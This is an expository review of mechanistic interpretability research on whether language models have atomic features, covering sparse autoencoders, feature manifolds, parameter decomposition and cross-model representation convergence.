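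Bhalla and colleagues trained SAEs of five designs on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, with between 64 and 256 latents active at a time. When they reconstructed each manifold from more and more latents, the reconstruction kept improving well after the number of latents exceeded the number of dimensions the manifold occupied, which indicates dilution. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* describes one latent that fired at the cold end of the temperature curve and another that fired at the hot end. Among the latents for years, some fired on years that shared a last digit, and others followed the decade.

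Years may also be reducible to simpler features. The decade and the final digit are plausible features in their own right, and the representation of 1987 may be the sum of "1980s" and "ends in 7". A smooth curve in a plot of activations is not enough to tell whether years are one multi-dimensional feature or a combination of simpler ones.

To recover a manifold from its fragments, Bhalla and colleagues grouped latents by how they fire. They let $s_i$ be $+1$ if latent $i$ is active and $-1$ if it isn't, and fitted the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets:

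$$\ln p(s) = c + \sum_i h_i s_i + \tfrac12 \sum_{i \ne j} J_{ij}\,s_i s_j.$$

The constant $c$ makes the probabilities add up to one, and $h_i$ accounts for how often a latent fires. The coupling $J_{ij}$ measures the direct relationship between two latents once the others are taken into account. Couplings are positive between latents that jointly capture a manifold, because they fire together, and strongly negative between latents that shatter it, because they fire in place of one another. A group can therefore include latents that hardly ever fire at the same time, such as those for Monday and Thursday.

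In a small test with nine latents, three each for days, colours and temperature, the couplings separated the groups clearly but cosine similarity did not. This is a reason to doubt that cosine similarity reliably finds multi-dimensional features, although Engels and colleagues did use it to find the weekday circle. Applied to a whole SAE, the new method recovered manifolds for temperature, colour and political bias, as well as one that nobody had been looking for, which represented the degree of measurement error in scientific text. Bhalla and colleagues still call the approach a workaround, because latents that respond to several things blur the groups. They add that latents can tile one surface in many equally good ways, which might explain why some latents change between training runs.

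### Blocks in place of directions

If fragmentation comes from the SAE's design, a different design might avoid it. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, replace each single direction with a block of $b$ directions:

$$\hat{x} = \sum_{g \in S} z_g D_g.$$

Here $D_g$ contains the directions of block $g$, and $z_g$ is a vector of $b$ coordinates that can be positive or negative. In the main versions, only the $k$ blocks with the longest $z_g$ stay active. The length of $z_g$ indicates how strongly a concept is present, and its direction indicates where on the manifold the input lies. Rotating the directions within a block and adjusting the coordinates to match changes neither the block's output nor the length of $z_g$, so the unit is the subspace rather than any single direction in it.

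On synthetic data made by adding together lines, circles, spheres and other shapes, the best-matching block recovered 93 to 97% of each shape's variance, while a single latent of a Top-k SAE recovered about 53%. The data followed the block method's assumptions, so a good score was expected.

For real activations, where the true units are unknown, Fel and colleagues compared how many bits each method needs to describe an activation to a given accuracy. Much of the saving from grouping directions into blocks comes from stating which units are active. With 1,000 blocks of three directions and ten blocks active, stating which are active takes $\log_2\binom{1000}{10}$, or about 78 bits, while an SAE with 30 of 3,000 latents active needs about 239. All of a block's coordinates must also be specified, active or not, which offsets part of the saving. In the image model DINOv3, the total number of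 bits was lowest for blocks of two to four dimensions. Even blocks with 16 dimensions available effectively used about three on average.

In an older image model, InceptionV1, researchers had found separate neurons for curves at different orientations, and SAEs had divided the orientations more finely. One block represented all the orientations as a single loop. Fel and colleagues conclude that the multiple latents were an artefact of SAEs. But their experiments all use image models, and orientation and lighting are more obviously continuous than most of what a text describes.

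Blocks also bring back the familiar problems of split and merged features, so a three-dimensional block is no more certain to be a unit than a single latent is. Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, tested blocks on artificial data with 64 straight features and 64 curved ones. Blocks recovered the features better than single SAE latents, with an average $R^2$ of 0.77 against 0.36, though grouping the SAE's latents after training raised its score to 0.65. But some curved features split across two blocks, even when there were exactly as many blocks as features, and which ones split varied between seeds. Some blocks also merged up to three unrelated straight features. A rule that makes overlapping blocks compete raised the share of well-recovered manifolds from 77% to 90%.

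### Can one-dimensional atoms make a circle?

Peng and colleagues reply that one-dimensional atoms can produce curved shapes if the atoms' activations are correlated. For example, suppose that each day of the week has its own atom and that the seven atoms' directions are perpendicular. A text about one day activates that day's atom at strength 1 and the atoms for the days before and after at strength 0.3. The seven resulting activations lie in a six-dimensional space, but the plane with the most variation contains 66% of the total, and in that plane the days form a perfect circle in the right order. If the neighbouring days' atoms stayed inactive, all pairs of days would be equally far apart and no plane would contain more of the variation than any other.

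Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, produced such a circle from features known to be one-dimensional. They recorded which of 10,000 words appeared in each of a set of Wikipedia passages, and trained a small network to compress each record into 1,000 numbers. Each word was a separate feature, either present or absent. January appears with February and December more often than with August, and the directions for the twelve months formed a circle in the network. When the network could use more numbers, these directions became closer to perpendicular and the circle disappeared. So a circle can be a compact way to store separate features that tend to occur together.

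Peng and colleagues looked for the same effect in Gemini's embeddings. For the 366 dates of a leap year, they kept only the activations of twelve month-related latents from their largest SAE. These twelve numbers gave a shape similar to that of the full 3,072-dimensional embeddings. The activations of eight colour latents gave a similar match for 374 colours. This analysis left out the decoder directions, so the shapes must come from the latents' activations.

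This shows that the atomic theory can accommodate manifolds, but it is weak evidence against multi-dimensional units. If the model's real unit were a curve for the time of year, an SAE would tile it with overlapping latents, and their activations would have the same shape. Peng and colleagues also chose the latents and the range of colours by inspecting the data.

Their own theory restricts when this reply holds. It requires any $2K$ atoms to be linearly independent, where $K$ is the number of atoms active at once. If $K$ is at least four, seven weekday atoms span seven dimensions, so they cannot all lie in one plane or even on a cone. In the example above, a third of the variation lies outside the plane of the circle. If the weekdays in a real model had almost no variation outside that plane, they could not be seven atoms of this kind.

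### Widening the definition, and testing it

Engels and colleagues keep the idea of basic units but drop the requirement that each be a single direction. In their revised hypothesis, an activation is a sparse sum of irreducible features, which may have several dimensions and occupy nearly perpendicular subspaces. Features are still atomic in this view, but the weekday feature is a plane, and "Tuesday" is a position in it. Each feature still occupies a flat subspace, so the revision keeps more of the linear representation hypothesis than the circular arrangement of weekdays suggests. However, the definition of "feature" could become too flexible, because the whole residual stream is also a subspace, and only a test for irreducibility prevents it from counting as one feature.

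A rotation test on existing models would help distinguish the two readings. A researcher could rotate the day in a question by less than one day's step, say 20 degrees, and measure how far the answer moves on its own circle in a later layer. If the model adds days by rotation, the answer should also turn by about 20 degrees. If it looks up separate days, the answer should stay near one day and then switch to the next. A second version would use five days to estimate how the question's circle maps to the answer's, then predict the other two. The mapping would carry over to those two days if the model uses a rotation, but there would be no reason to expect this if it uses a lookup table.

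Neither version would show why the circle exists. Prieto and colleagues propose checking whether the shape follows the pattern of co-occurrence in the data. They trained a second network to predict the direction of one US city from another, using data in which no two cities tended to occur together. It still learned a map, because the task required coordinates. Its accuracy fell from 98% to 93% when they kept only the directions representing those coordinates, and to 22% when they removed those directions.

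The full experiment would combine these two cases by training small language models on four versions of the same text, varying whether neighbouring days tend to appear together and whether the text contains sums with days. If a circle appeared only when neighbouring days occur together, that would favour correlated one-dimensional atoms. If it appeared whenever the text contained sums, even after shuffling which days occur together, that would favour a two-dimensional unit. Prieto and colleagues leave the question open for real language models, where both causes may be at work. Co-occurrence could produce the circle, and the model could then use it for arithmetic. "Tuesday" might then act as a separate feature in a news report and as an angle in a calendar sum.

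## Can one model use several sets of features at once?

If a model represents "Tuesday" as a separate feature in one computation and as an angle in another, each description is right for a different part of the model. Different computations could also use different sets of features even if every feature is a single direction. A dictionary doesn't easily allow for this because it describes each activation once, as one sum of features.

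### A thousand animals in fifty dimensions

A researcher who also works on the weight-based methods described below illustrated the problem with a thought experiment in which a language model represents 1,000 animals in 50 dimensions of its activation space. The axes stand for attributes such as size, furriness and tail length, and each animal's direction is a particular combination of them. Some circuits (groups of weights that together carry out one computation) respond to particular animals. For example, a circuit might look up where elephants live. Other circuits respond to attributes. To predict whether an animal will trouble someone with allergies, the model only needs the furriness attribute. The model may also use the same "size" direction for houses and economies.

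Let $f_i$ be the animal directions and $g_j$ the attribute directions, all of length one, with the attributes perpendicular to each other. Either set rebuilds the activation exactly:

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{1000} c_i f_i = \sum_{j=1}^{50} s_j g_j.$$

Adding the two sums gives $2x$. Halving all the coefficients corrects the total but makes the individual values wrong. Suppose $x$ is the elephant direction because the text is about an elephant. A circuit that reads "elephant" takes the dot product of $x$ with that direction and gets 1, but the halved dictionary gives "elephant" a coefficient of only 0.5. The other half of the circuit's input seems to come from the fifty attributes, which contribute 0.01 each on average. A diagram based on this dictionary would connect the circuit to 51 latents, although the circuit reads only one direction.

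All 1,050 features in this example are linear, one-dimensional and used by the model's circuits, but no dictionary can contain them all at the values the circuits read. A better encoder would not fix this, because each set of features already accounts for the whole activation.

The readings are slightly noisy because two random directions in 50 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about $1/\sqrt{50}$, or 0.14, either positive or negative. "Elephant" therefore overlaps with "size" about as much as with "parrot". When "elephant" has a strength of 1, the highest reading among the other 999 animals is usually about 0.4, so a circuit with a suitable threshold can still pick out the right animal.

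An SAE with enough latents would probably learn the animals, since one active latent is sparser than fifty. Peng and colleagues' uniqueness theorem implies that the animals are the only exact dictionary of 1,000 directions with one active at a time, provided each animal's strength varies. But the theorem doesn't take into account which features the circuits read, so a unique dictionary can still omit features that the model uses. In a smaller dictionary that has to cover many subjects, fifty attributes might be a better use of latents than 1,000 animals. Changing the dictionary size could then switch the SAE from one real set of features to the other.

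An SAE may also find features that no circuit uses. For example, the first half of a model might turn a request for a drawing into fifty attributes, such as tail length, and the second half might draw whatever those attributes describe. An SAE trained on the second half might find a "giraffe" latent, even though that half uses only the attributes.

### Are the attributes more basic?

Several people objected that the attributes are the true base units and that an animal is only a common combination of them, as "blue square" combines a colour and a shape. In the example, the model can't represent an elephant separately from its attributes, so it would represent an elephant and a rabbit identically if a story gave them the same values for all fifty.

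Another objection was that further training could leave a model's circuits reading different directions for the same concept. Suppose the model later learns which animals' names score well in Scrabble. New circuits might read an "elephant" direction that includes this attribute, while older circuits continue to read the original one.

The example's author replied that describing the model only in terms of attributes makes the animal circuits unreadable. The elephant circuit would have fifty connections, typically with weights of about 0.14, and nothing about them would suggest elephants. The author argued that one could use the same reasoning to call neurons the base units, since every feature is some combination of neurons. In the Scrabble case, the author said, a good tool should report two similar but distinct directions.

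The objection is right that the elephant direction isn't atomic, because it is a sum of simpler directions that the model also uses. But this doesn't show that attributes are enough to describe what the model computes. The comparison with neurons is also too strong, because the attributes in the example have their own circuits, which makes them better candidates for units than arbitrary coordinates.

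The example is less troubling if each animal also has a label that is independent of its attributes. Suppose these labels occupy another 50 dimensions. A dictionary of 1,000 labels and 50 attributes then rebuilds the activation exactly and gives the right values to any circuit that reads just a label or just an attribute. The author suspected that the problem would remain, and it does if circuits read an animal's label and attributes together. They might do so because the typical overlap between animals falls from 0.14 in 50 dimensions to 0.10 in 100, which makes the animals easier to tell apart. Researchers have to look at a real model's weights to find out how its circuits read them.

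### Reading features off the weights

The author's proposed remedy is to break the weights into simple mechanisms and see which directions each one reads. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) gives the motivation for this approach: if training writes mechanisms into the weights, that is a natural place to look for them. In the animals example, part of a weight matrix might be

$$W = u_1 f_{\text{elephant}}^{\mathsf T} + u_2\, g_{\text{size}}^{\mathsf T}.$$

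Each term is a rank-one matrix, which reads one direction and writes another. Applied to an activation, the matrix gives

$$Wx = (f_{\text{elephant}} \cdot x)\,u_1 + (g_{\text{size}} \cdot x)\,u_2.$$

Both features now appear at the values the circuits read. The terms have to add up to the weights rather than the activation, so including both features doesn't count the activation twice.

However, the weights don't determine the terms by themselves. The same matrix also equals

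$$(u_1 + u_2)\,f_{\text{elephant}}^{\mathsf T} + u_2\,(g_{\text{size}} - f_{\text{elephant}})^{\mathsf T},$$

which reads a direction that means "size minus elephant". As with dictionaries, researchers need a further rule to choose between decompositions. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), which introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition, requires the components to be faithful, minimal and simple. They should add up to the original weights, the model should need as few of them as possible on any one input, and each should involve as little machinery as possible.

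The attribution-based method treats all of a network's weights as one long vector and splits it into a sum of vectors of the same length. For each input, it uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output, and keeps the $k$ most important. It then runs the network with only those components and adjusts them until the output matches the original. It also uses a penalty that favours low-rank components.

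This proved hard to use. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, point out that each component takes as much memory as the whole network, that gradients can misjudge importance, and that researchers have to choose $k$ in advance. Their own method splits each weight matrix into rank-one subcomponents, $u_c v_c^{\mathsf T}$, and trains a small function to predict how important each one is on a given input. This importance, $g_c$, ranges from 0 to 1. During training, the method multiplies each subcomponent by a partly random mask:

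$$m_c = g_c + (1-g_c)\,r_c, \qquad W' = \sum_c m_c\,u_c v_c^{\mathsf T},$$

where $r_c$ is a random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 always stays fully on, while one with an importance of 0 can take any strength from zero to full. The network's output should stay the same whatever the random numbers are. A penalty on the importances pushes as many as possible towards zero.

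The random masks keep the method from missing important subcomponents whose effects cancel out. Suppose two subcomponents add 3 and −3 to the same output. Removing both changes nothing, so a method that only removed them together might classify both as unimportant. Random masks sometimes remove only one, which changes the output, so the method has to classify both as important. In toy networks with known mechanisms, the method recovered all the mechanisms, including in cases where its predecessor had worked poorly.

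### Results in language models

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Random masks rarely include the most damaging combinations, so they added a search for masks that change the output as much as possible. They divided 24 weight matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, of which about 10,000 remained in use. For a typical token, 205 of these were important.

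Keeping only the important subcomponents raised the model's prediction loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. The corresponding estimate for the best early SAE on GPT-4 is 10%, but that SAE replaced activations at only one layer of a much larger model, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

Some of the subcomponents had clear roles. In one attention layer, a pair of them detected "it" followed by a form of "to be". Another pair directed attention to recent tokens. Researchers often treat an attention layer's parallel parts, called heads, as units, but this pair had substantial weight in several heads. Removing the interaction between its two subcomponents eliminated attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them. None of these examples involves two sets of features in the same space, so they don't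 show whether real models resemble the thought experiment.

Decomposing a whole model takes a lot of computation. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, decompose only the mechanisms that matter for chosen inputs and leave the rest of each matrix undivided. For code in CSS, a language for styling web pages, they found 1,638 subcomponents in the same four-layer model, with about 7% of the computation that the full decomposition took. A model with only these subcomponents still predicted CSS fairly well but failed on English and on other programming languages.

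They also studied a 12-layer model using just two prompts, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which Python programmers normally complete with "np" and "pd". They took two pairs of subcomponents, each with one for "numpy" and one for "pandas", and within each pair swapped the directions that the subcomponents write, but not the directions they read. The model then completed "numpy" with "pd" and "pandas" with "np", and its predictions on most other text barely changed. The method's training does not include such swaps, so this is good evidence that it correctly identified what these subcomponents read and write, although short memorised phrases are an easy case.

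The targeted results were also fairly consistent. In the four-layer model, decomposing both prompts together gave 77 subcomponents, and 69 of them had a strong match when Vigouroux and Sharkey decomposed the prompts separately. Runs with different seeds agreed well, especially on the directions that subcomponents read. But two short prompts produce only a few activations, so those directions had little room to vary. Vigouroux and Sharkey also note that targeted subcomponents differ from those in a full decomposition, so the choice of text still affects the result.

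### What the researcher still chooses

Decomposing weights removes much of the dependence on dictionary size. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of subcomponents allowed from half to four times the baseline, the number active at least once per million tokens stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. The transcoders they tested for comparison, which are similar to SAEs but predict an MLP's output from its input, used nearly all their latents at both sizes.

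The difference comes from the masks. Suppose the method replaced one "elephant" mechanism with two copies, one for texts about zoos and one for texts about safaris. On a text about zoos, marking only the zoo copy as important would give the right output if the safari copy were always off. But the masks often leave the safari copy partly on, which makes the output too strong.

The number of subcomponents is stable, but the subcomponents themselves vary between seeds. When each was matched to its most similar counterpart from another seed, the average cosine similarity was 0.52 for the directions they read and 0.48 for those they write. Untrained subcomponents scored 0.13, while transcoders trained in the usual way scored 0.81 or 0.61, depending on the design. The training objective may explain much of the gap between the trained subcomponents and these transcoders, because transcoders trained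 to preserve the model's output, as the subcomponents are, scored only 0.44 and 0.35. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions instead of one correct set.

The low similarity between runs also weakens one of their tests for splitting. Only 2.7% of subcomponents in the smallest decomposition had more than one match in the largest, compared with 57% of latents for one type of transcoder. But if few subcomponents have even one match, few will have several, whether or not any have split.

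The measure of simplicity also affects what counts as a mechanism. Suppose one circuit links "elephant" to "Africa" and another links "giraffe" to "Africa". Both write the same direction, $u$, so their sum is also a single rank-one matrix:

$$u f_{\text{elephant}}^{\mathsf T} + u f_{\text{giraffe}}^{\mathsf T} = u\,(f_{\text{elephant}} + f_{\text{giraffe}})^{\mathsf T}.$$

If the animals never appear together, the penalty on importance is the same for one mechanism as for two. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore add a second penalty, roughly $n \log_2(1+n)$ for a subcomponent that is important on $n$ tokens in a batch. If each animal matters on 8 tokens, this penalty is about 51 for two subcomponents and about 65 for a combined one, so training favours two. The weights are identical either way, so the choice between the descriptions depends on the penalty. They chose its form largely by experiment,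 and consider a general measure of simplicity an open problem. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) likewise proposes designing the training loss to make the components interpretable and useful for editing weights. These goals are reasonable, but researchers choose them, and different goals might favour different components.

Researchers also have to decide which subcomponents belong together, since one mechanism can span several matrices. Bushnaq and colleagues look for the grouping that minimises

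$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} s_i\,(\log_2 k + \alpha\, r_i),$$

where $k$ is the number of groups, $s_i$ is how often group $i$ is important, and $r_i$ is the number of subcomponents in it. A higher $\alpha$ favours smaller groups. Take 10,000 groups and two subcomponents that are important equally often. At $\alpha = 10$, they merge if one is important at least 60% of the time that the other is. At $\alpha = 50$, the figure is 88%. Bushnaq and colleagues did not tune $\alpha$ carefully and mostly interpreted subcomponents one at a time.

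There is also no agreed standard for how well a decomposition should withstand harmful masks. After 20 steps of searching for such a mask, the model's predictions differed from the original's by a KL divergence of 0.83, where zero means identical predictions. After 320 steps, the divergence was 40. Some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents therefore matter a great deal. But it would be unreasonable to require a perfect score, because in superposition each inactive circuit adds a little noise. This noise mostly cancels out, but a thorough search could keep only the noise that pushes the output one way.

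The method in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* would also have trouble separating many circuits that the model uses on every token, or circuits whose use is perfectly correlated, as a comment in an online discussion of the paper acknowledges. The attribute circuits in the animals example could be perfectly correlated. If every animal activates all of them, the model never uses "size" without "furriness" on text about animals. Text about houses might let the method separate the two, but without such text it would find "elephant" more easily than "size", as an SAE would.

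### What a latent does

Weights can also help researchers understand the latents of an existing SAE. The usual way to describe a latent is to look at the texts on which it fires. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, instead calculate which tokens it recognises and which it makes more likely:

$$t_i^{\text{in}} = W_E\, e_i, \qquad t_i^{\text{out}} = W_U^{\mathsf T}\,\mathrm{Norm}(d_i).$$

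Here $e_i$ is the latent's encoder direction and $d_i$ its decoder direction. $W_E$ contains the token embeddings, and $W_U$ converts the final activation into a score for each possible next token. $\mathrm{Norm}$ is the model's final rescaling step. Both results contain one score per token in the vocabulary. For example, "freezer", "ice" and "frozen" were among the tokens that one latent in Gemma 2 9B promoted most. Liu and Deng also calculate how the decoder direction affects the next attention layer, since a latent can help direct attention without being tied to a particular token.

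Liu and Deng counted a latent as semantic if its ten highest-scoring tokens had similar spellings and embeddings, and if its scores were concentrated on a few tokens. About a quarter of latents in two Gemma 2 models passed when judged by the tokens they promote. This share depends on thresholds that Liu and Deng set using one layer of each model, but the pattern across layers changed little when they varied the thresholds. In Llama 3.1 8B, almost no latents in the first layers passed when judged by the tokens they promote, but over half did in the last layer. When latents were judged by the tokens they recognise instead, the share that passed was high in the first layers and negligible after the first third of the model.

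Interventions supported these results. Liu and Deng removed semantic latents in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B and measured the change in the score of each latent's top token. In 88 to 100% of comparisons, depending on the model and layer, the change was larger than when they removed a non-semantic latent of matching size that fired at the same position.

This approach could improve comparisons between dictionaries, because two latents that fire on the same texts may still have different effects on the model. But it can only describe latents that the SAE has learned. If an SAE had learned the 1,000 animals, a similar analysis might show that its "elephant" latent affects circuits for both elephants and size, but the dictionary would still have no latent for size.

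## Do different models share the same features?

Most of the evidence so far comes from dictionaries that describe a single model. A further test is whether separately trained models learn the same features. Such models start from different random weights and may differ in size, architecture and training text. If they still learned the same features, a plausible reason would be that the world, or the task of predicting text, favours those features over the alternatives.

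Peng and colleagues call such shared units "platonic atoms". In their account, two models would represent a text $x$ as

$$f(x) = A\,z(x), \qquad f'(x) = A'\,z(x).$$

The directions in $A$ and $A'$ can be completely different. The models share only $z$, the list of atoms and their strengths. Larger models might learn more of this list, which would make them more alike. Peng and colleagues compare models to human languages, nearly all of which have words for "five", "river" and "year". But people can define a year in simpler terms, so a concept can be widely shared without being indivisible.

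### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when some learn from images and others from text. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In this analogy, images and sentences are shadows of the same world, and a good enough model of either would have to represent the world that produces them.

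Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect different models' representations to converge. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few tasks, larger models are more likely to find the best representation, and networks tend to learn simple solutions.

Two models may have different numbers of dimensions, so researchers can't compare their activation vectors directly. Instead, they compare how each model relates inputs to one another. Huh and colleagues describe a representation by its kernel, the table of inner products between inputs:

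$$K(x, y) = \langle f(x), f(y) \rangle.$$

Huh and colleagues' main measure of similarity is the share of each input's $k$ nearest neighbours that two models have in common. Among 78 vision models, those that performed better on a set of standard tasks were also more alike. They also compared language models, given captions, with vision models, given the matching pictures. Better language models aligned more closely with vision models, but the score reached only 0.16 out of 1. The comparison used ten neighbours and 1,024 caption-picture pairs, so about 1.6 of the ten neighbours agreed, compared with about 0.1 by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

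### Correcting the scores

Some of the reported convergence came from the measures. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identify two problems. The first affects measures such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares whole kernels. For two unrelated sets of random vectors with independent coordinates, its usual version gives a score of about

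$$\frac{d}{n+d},$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions and $n$ the number of inputs. With 1,024 of each, the score is about 0.5 even though the vectors have nothing in common. Wider models can therefore seem more alike. The second problem is that researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best score. Deeper models offer more pairs of layers, so the best score tends to be higher by chance.

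To correct for both problems, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the inputs so that captions no longer matched their pictures, and calculated the scores again. They repeated this many times to find a threshold $\tau$ that unrelated inputs would rarely exceed, then rescaled the original score $s$ as

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\, 0\right).$$

When the original score was the best over all layers, they also took the best over all layers after each shuffle.

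Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes distance, another measure of overall geometry, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For shared nearest neighbours, it stayed near 0.85. The representations of more capable models are therefore more alike in which inputs are close together, but there is little evidence that they are more alike in the distances between inputs. Gröger and colleagues call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis and regard it as a refinement of the Platonic one. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) also favours shared structure over shared geometry. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out that four studies reached conflicting conclusions about the same models because they used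 different criteria.

Architecture may explain some of the similarity too. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) found that untrained language models had a CKA of 0.864 with one another, compared with 0.612 for trained ones. They attribute much of the similarity to the shared transformer design. Untrained networks also preserve structure from their input, so the text itself may contribute. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) found that architecture type predicted CKA between middle layers better than the company or the origin of the training data did. Its result for nearest neighbours was inconclusive.

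### Why alignment says little about atoms

Even a perfect alignment score would not show that models have atoms, because the kernel stays the same when every activation is rotated. For any rotation $R$,

$$\langle R f(x), R f(y) \rangle = \langle f(x), f(y) \rangle.$$

Alignment scores based on inner products don't show whether a representation has natural units. Suppose one model places texts evenly around a circle, and a second model has the same circle turned by 30 degrees. All inner products agree, so the score is perfect, but no pair of axes describes the circle better than any other. Now suppose every text lies on one of two perpendicular lines, one for "blue" and one for "square", and the second model again has a copy turned by 30 degrees. The score is still perfect, but a sparse decomposition can now identify the two lines.

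However, if we already knew that one model had atoms, perfect alignment would show that the other had the same ones. When two kernels are identical, one representation must be a rotation or mirror image of the other. Any sparse dictionary for the first model then works for the second, with the directions rotated or reflected and the strengths unchanged, so the two models have the same atoms or none at all. Real alignment scores are too far from perfect for this argument to apply.

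The endpoint that Huh and colleagues propose has the same limitation. In an idealised world, they prove that certain learning methods lead to a representation with

$$\langle f(x), f(y) \rangle = \ln\frac{P(x,y)}{P(x)\,P(y)} + c,$$

where $P(x,y)$ is the probability that $x$ and $y$ occur close together and $c$ is a constant. If two things occur together four times as often as chance would predict, their inner product is $\ln 4$, or about 1.39, plus the constant. This fixes the inner products but not the axes. Even if every model reached this endpoint, we would need a further assumption, such as sparsity, to get from it to a list of atoms. The proof also requires that images and text contain the same information about the world, which Huh and colleagues acknowledge is not strictly true.

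Models can also have the same atoms and score badly. Suppose two models both use perpendicular directions for "blue" and "square", but one represents colour twice as strongly as shape, and the other does the reverse. The nearest neighbour of a blue square is then a blue circle in the first model and a red square in the second. We need to compare the models' individual features to find out whether they share atoms.

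### Matching latents between models

Peng and colleagues did this with SAEs for their two embedding models. They compared latents by the correlation between their activations on about 89 million texts, because Gemini's directions have 3,072 dimensions and Nemotron's have 4,096. In the dictionaries of 131,072 latents, about 11,000 pairs (roughly 8% of each dictionary) had a correlation of at least 0.7, and about 27,000 (roughly 21%) had a correlation of at least 0.5. The shared latents include ones for mechanical bearings, trade tariffs, comments in source code, and the plant genus milkvetch.

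Chance is unlikely to explain such high correlations across so many texts, but a match does not mean that two latents represent the same feature. Suppose that one latent fires on texts about dogs and another on texts about dogs or cats. If the two animals are equally common and rarely appear together, and each latent is simply on or off, the correlation is about

$$\sqrt{\tfrac12} \approx 0.71.$$

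This is enough for a match at a threshold of 0.7, but that threshold can also exclude latents that seem closely related. In one pair with a correlation of only 0.35, the latents from both models respond to explanations of what a term usually refers to.

The 8% figure probably understates how much the models share. Paulo and Belrose found that even two SAEs trained on the same model can learn mostly different latents, so we shouldn't expect SAEs for two different models to have matching latents for every feature the models share.

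As the dictionaries grew, the number of matches between Gemini and Nemotron rose, but the share of latents with a match generally fell. This fits the idea that larger dictionaries add rarer features, which SAEs recover less reliably. The trend also shows that matches between models are not a good test of atomicity, because a larger share of latents matched in small dictionaries, which contain many composed latents according to Peng and colleagues.

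In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Lan, Torr and colleagues compared language models, including pairs from the Pythia, Gemma and Llama families. They matched latents between models by how they fired, then removed matches that responded to things like punctuation, had no strongly activating word in common, or involved several latents with the same partner. Typically about 20% of matches remained. They then compared how the remaining latents' decoder directions were arranged in each model.

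Lan and colleagues compared SAE latents from one layer each of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Their similarity was 0.70 on a measure that allows linear transformations of each set of directions, compared with 0.009 for random pairings. On a stricter measure, based on the distances between latents, it was only 0.195, though random pairings scored below 0.001. Related latents therefore have a similar arrangement in both models, but not the same geometry. This is a weaker finding than shared atoms, and Lan and colleagues say they do not measure whether SAEs find "true features".

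As a control, Lan and colleagues compared SAEs for Pythia-70M with SAEs for a copy with random weights. The similarity scores were very low, and only about 1% of pairs survived the filters. This suggests that the similarities between trained models do not come from the text alone. However, they trained the SAEs for this control on much less text than the public ones. With such SAEs, only 2 to 4% of pairs survived even between trained models, so the 1% should be compared with that figure rather than the usual 20%.

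### One dictionary for four models

Researchers can also train a single dictionary on several models at once. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) does this for four language models of about a billion parameters each, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. The dictionary has 32,768 latents, with 128 active at a time. Each model has its own encoder and its own decoder directions, so the models share only the list of latents, much as in Peng and colleagues' equation. Because the four models tokenize text differently, Ognev and colleagues matched up the points where all four had processed the same text.

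The shared dictionary explained 80.3% of the variance on average, while a separate SAE for each model explained 83.1%. For each latent, Ognev and colleagues listed the 50 positions in the text where it was most active in each model. For a typical latent, 31.5 of the 50 positions were the same in all four models, where chance would give almost none.

The training objective rewards this agreement. All four models must use the same active latents, and the activations of one model's latents must help to reconstruct the other models' activations. When Ognev and colleagues removed the second requirement in an earlier, smaller experiment, the correlation between models fell from 0.874 to 0.698, and the overlap in the top 50 positions fell from 20 to 10. Reconstruction of each model's own activations barely changed. So at least two dictionaries described the models about equally well, and the objective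 determined whether the SAE learned the one with more agreement between models.

The comparison with separate SAEs is better evidence, because nothing in their training pushed them toward the same features. When Ognev and colleagues matched each latent with its closest counterparts in the other models, a typical latent had 13.5 of its top 50 positions in common across all four. This is less than half the overlap in the shared dictionary, but far above chance.

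They also froze the shared dictionary and added models that had played no part in creating it, training only each new model's encoder and decoder. When they held out each of the four original models in turn, the frozen dictionary explained about 98% as much variance as a dedicated SAE. It also worked for a model from another developer and for one that mostly uses a different form of attention. This shows that the new models contain the information needed to activate the shared latents, but that information could also support composed latents. For example, if a model represents "blue" and "square" separately, each at strength one, an encoder can add the two strengths and subtract one to get a "blue square" latent.

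Ognev and colleagues do not present the dictionary as a list of atoms. It has, for example, two separate latents for the word "United". Measures of what the latents respond to and how they affect the output correlated at only about 0.5 between models, so models may use the same latent in partly different ways.

### Shared text and shared methods

Agreement between models may come from what their SAEs have in common. Peng and colleagues trained both SAEs on the same texts, from datasets that Nvidia had also used to fine-tune Nemotron. Two SAEs with the same limit on active latents could also both learn a composed latent such as "blue square", as with repeated runs on one model. The two latents' activations would then match almost perfectly, even if both models had separate atoms for the colour and the shape.

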